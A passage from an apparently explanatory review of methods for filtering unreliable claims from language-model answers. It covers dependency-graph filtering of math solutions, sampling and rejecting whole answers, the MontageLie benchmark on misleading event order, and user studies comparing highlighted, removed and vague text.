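| 1. The slope is −3/2 | .90 | Kept | Kept |
| 2. The slope is also −9/(*p*−2) | .60 | Removed | Removed |
| 3. Setting these equal gives an equation for *p* | .85 | Kept | Removed |
| 4. So *p* is 8 | .90 | Kept | Removed |

One low score can therefore remove a whole chain of good steps. To make this less likely, one version of the method averages each step's score with the median score of the steps that build on it. Step 2 would then get about .74, because the later steps have high scores, and a threshold of .70 would keep all four steps.

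The graph can also remove a true statement that depends on a mistake. In the earlier problem, GPT-4 chose −7 and 7 and added them to get 0. The sum is true but suggests a wrong answer. If the graph links the sum to the choice of integers, deleting the wrong choice also deletes the sum.

Calibration works as before, except that a filtered solution passes only if it is coherently factual. If annotators judge the filtered solutions directly, the lower bound holds even when the graphs are poor, although a poor graph may cause the filter to delete too much. The researchers also tried a less laborious kind of annotation, which labels each step once and relies on an accurate graph to show which other steps it depends on. This version worked on competition problems from MATH when the researchers checked the results against direct judgements of the filtered solutions, but it was somewhat miscalibrated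 on FELM, a set of word problems.

On the MATH problems, the ordinary filter fell short of its target under the stricter definition. The graph filter reached 90% while keeping close to 80% of the steps, and 85% while keeping nearly 90%. Assuming that every step depends on all earlier steps removed more text at most targets. Applying the graph after ordinary filtering also produced coherent solutions, but it often overshot the target and so deleted more than the target required.

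The researchers then gave the filtered solutions back to GPT and asked it to fill in what was missing. Its error rate when solving the problems from scratch was 28%.

| Target | Error rate after completing graph-filtered solutions | Error rate after completing ordinarily filtered solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 26% |
| 90% | 11% | 17% |
| 85% | 14% | 19% |

A partial solution with its supporting steps seems much easier to continue than a collection of true fragments. People may also find it easier to follow, but this is less certain because language models graded readability in the paper's test.

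A coherent solution can still be incomplete. At the 90% target, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained the correct final answer, the same share as with ordinary filtering. The definition of coherence doesn't require relevance either, so a logically sound digression would satisfy it.

The method also doesn't transfer easily to biographies. When the researchers tried to build graphs for the FActScore biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and contained loops, since most facts about a person don't follow from one another. A graph could still link a claim to its caveat, so that the output includes a description of one John Estes only with the warning that there are others. This relation would differ from deducibility and need its own instructions and tests.

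### Rejecting whole answers and drawing again

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* argues that deleting claims from a finished answer can produce text that the model itself would have been unlikely to write. Its system instead samples several complete answers and discards those that look too risky.

A separate language model scores each claim on the assumption that all the earlier claims in the answer are correct. The system multiplies the scores, much as Noh and colleagues do, but uses the product to accept or reject the whole answer. It then chooses at random among the accepted answers and an abstention, which has a small fixed weight β. If a share *a* of the sampled answers passes, the probability of abstaining is

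$$\frac{\beta}{\beta+(1-\beta)a} .$$

With β at 5%, the system abstains about 12% of the time if four of ten answers pass, 34% if one passes, and always if none does. The researchers calibrate the cut-off on answers sampled from the unmodified model, so they don't need new answers for every cut-off they consider. As with the share of false claims, a stricter cut-off can raise the average error, so they replace the estimated error with a more cautious version that never rises as the cut-off gets stricter.

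In tests on biographies and mathematics, the method met its targets and produced more useful answers than filtering afterwards, especially when claims depended on one another. An accepted answer also keeps its caveats and its original order. For John Estes, the method could accept a sampled answer unchanged if it listed only real people and kept the warning.

The product of the claim scores favours short answers, though. If every claim scores .98, a five-claim answer has a product of .90 and a 25-claim answer has a product of .60. A cut-off between the two would select brief biographies, which a reader could mistake for complete ones. The system also keeps anything misleading in the accepted answer, because it scores only the truth of each claim.

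### True events in a false order

A text can mislead without leaving anything out. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, she breaks up with him, and she later goes out with John. A second version reorders these events so that the evening with John seems to have provoked the violence. Every event happened, but the reader now blames Amy. Grice's maxim of manner explains the effect, since readers expect a writer to tell events in the order they happened.

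Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark called MontageLie from 1,303 pairs of long texts and summaries, taken from books and television scripts. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new story by adding the events one at a time, each following the last. The easiest of these false stories reverse the order of 80–90% of event pairs, and the hardest only 5–15%. Two people checked 200 of the stories and found that nearly all preserved the events but changed the meaning.

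The table shows how well several checkers separated the true summaries from the lies. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Checker | What it checks | Easiest lies | Hardest lies | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o mini | Single claims | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole text | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o mini | Whole text | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
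| DoveScore with GPT-4o mini | Claims and their order | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

These are small or older models, and a current one would probably do better when given the whole text. But a stronger verifier wouldn't fix this problem with FActScore, because if each event is in the source, even a perfect verifier will mark every claim in both versions as supported.

DoveScore, the researchers' own method, separates events from descriptive facts such as "octopuses have three hearts". It checks each fact against the source, then has a model put the confirmed events in the order given by the source and in the order given by the new text. If *w* is the share of facts that are events, the score is

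$$\text{DoveScore}=w\,S_E\,S_O+(1-w)\,S_D ,$$

where *S_E* and *S_D* are the shares of events and descriptive facts that the source supports, and *S_O* is one minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Suppose a text has four events and four descriptive facts, all true, but puts the last event first. Three of the six pairs are then reversed, so *S_O* is 0.5 and the DoveScore is 0.75. FActScore would give the same text full marks.

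DoveScore was much better than FActScore with the same model, but barely better than asking that model to judge the whole text, and slightly worse on the hardest lies. In those, one or two misplaced events may change the story without lowering the score much. Zheng and colleagues say the sorting step most needs work.

In factuality filters, the merge step is the obvious place for the order of events to go wrong. Mohri and Hashimoto prompt GPT-4 to merge claims without adding information, but they don't prompt it to keep events in order. Deleting claims can mislead in a similar way even when the order is preserved. If a filter removed the mention of Mike's violence from the true version, the reader would learn only that Amy left him and later went out with someone else.

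### How readers respond to removed and marked text

A provider could leave doubtful text in place and mark it, so that readers see the whole answer and decide for themselves. Early studies were encouraging. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), participants compared six ways of displaying factuality scores with a plain answer, and all six raised their trust in the model. People who initially trusted the answer became more sceptical, particularly when the scores applied to phrases, while those who initially distrusted it became more trusting. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) describes later experiments with 208 people, whose results favoured a design that coloured every phrase according to its score. Participants trusted that design and found it easier to check than plain text.

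Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, compared marking text with removing it. They divided 148 IBM employees into five groups and asked them to imagine being journalists writing about little-known people. Each participant read four ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore dataset, in which about 43% of the facts were wrong. After each biography, they judged whether a statement about the person was correct, with a Wikipedia link for checking.

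| What participants saw | Trust in the system (1–5) | Correct judgements | Completeness rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 3.22 | 78% | 3.45 |
| False text highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 3.39 |
| True text highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 3.61 |
| False text removed and replaced by "[..]" | 3.87 | 86% | 3.07 |
| False text made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 3.43 |

Trust was significantly higher in the last two groups than in the other three. Those two groups also judged statements significantly better than people who saw the false text highlighted, though not significantly better than people who saw the original answer. Completeness ratings didn't differ significantly.

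This result seems to favor filters that leave no known errors, because Do and Geyer used human labels to decide what to remove and corrected the vague versions by hand. Participants were therefore right to trust the filtered biographies more. A real filter with a 90% target lets errors through in up to 10% of answers, and the study can't show whether readers would adjust their trust to that.

Perfect labels also made the judgement task easier, because any statement missing from a filtered biography was false. With a real filter, many missing statements are true, so a reader who assumes they are false will often be wrong. The participants would also have struggled to notice gaps, since their average familiarity with the people was 1.05 on a five-point scale. Do and Geyer suggest that this may explain why participants didn't rate the shortened biographies as significantly less complete.

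The poor result for highlighted errors is surprising because the highlights marked exactly the false facts. Participants could have done very well by rejecting whatever was highlighted, but they were right only two-thirds of the time. They opened the Wikipedia link in 37% of tasks, compared with 58% for the original answer, though that difference wasn't significant. They may have misunderstood what the colour meant or doubted the system that produced the highlights.

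Highlights can also make an answer look better supported than it is. *HoT* (2025), which has a model highlight the facts its answer uses, warns that readers may accept wrong answers because of the highlighting. When a second model rated the highlights, it gave low confidence to 13.8% of those in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in correct ones. These ratings could help readers a little, but 73.0% of the highlights in wrong answers still got a high rating. *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of answers based on retrieved documents, also found that people's trust didn't always match the answers' objective quality.

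### Marks that explain the doubt

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people read long answers and say what they doubted. The readers questioned words, sentences and whole passages, but also the relations between statements. One noticed that an answer described an object as observed in 1054 and then as first detected in 1968. A filter that scores each claim separately could easily keep both.

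U-Lens marks doubtful words, passages and relations, ranks them, and explains what might be wrong and how to check it. In a test, 18 people each used U-Lens for one answer and, for another, a simpler display that labelled the support for every sentence as low, medium or high. They could check only five items before passing the answer to a colleague. With U-Lens, they took 22 minutes instead of 29 and made an average of 0.13 checks on items that contained no error, compared with 1.75. Their judgements were correct 72.5% of the time, compared with 62.5%, but with so few participants this difference wasn't significant.

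Marking can mislead readers much as omission does, because they may treat unmarked text as safe. One participant said they hadn't read the unmarked parts very carefully, and another said they would never check an unmarked sentence. Six of the 18 participants worried that jumping between marked items gave them a fragmented understanding of the answer.

### Silent removal or visible marking?

Mohri and Hashimoto's filter removes claims silently whenever at least one claim survives, but no study here tests silent removal. Do and Geyer considered it, but most of the six people they interviewed while designing their study preferred a visible "[..]". One pointed out that the remaining parts of a long paragraph might not connect, so readers should know that something is missing. The higher trust in their experiment was therefore for answers in which readers could see that text had been removed.

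That makes visible removal the safer default. It keeps doubtful claims away from readers who might believe them, and makes readers less likely to assume the answer is complete. Marking doubtful claims but leaving them in place suits readers with the time and sources to check them, such as an editor working on a draft. The provider would then have to explain that its guarantee covers only the unmarked text. Do and Geyer propose a compromise in which readers can reveal hidden text by hovering over it.

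A bare "[..]" wouldn't have been enough in the John Estes answer, because it doesn't show that the missing text was about other people. A short note could: "This answer originally listed several people named John Estes. Entries that could not be confirmed have been removed." The note describes what the system did without asserting any of the deleted entries, so it can be accurate even if some of those men never existed. A program could add a count of deleted claims automatically, but recognizing that the claims were about different people would probably take a language model, and the provider would have to include that model's mistakes in the calibration.
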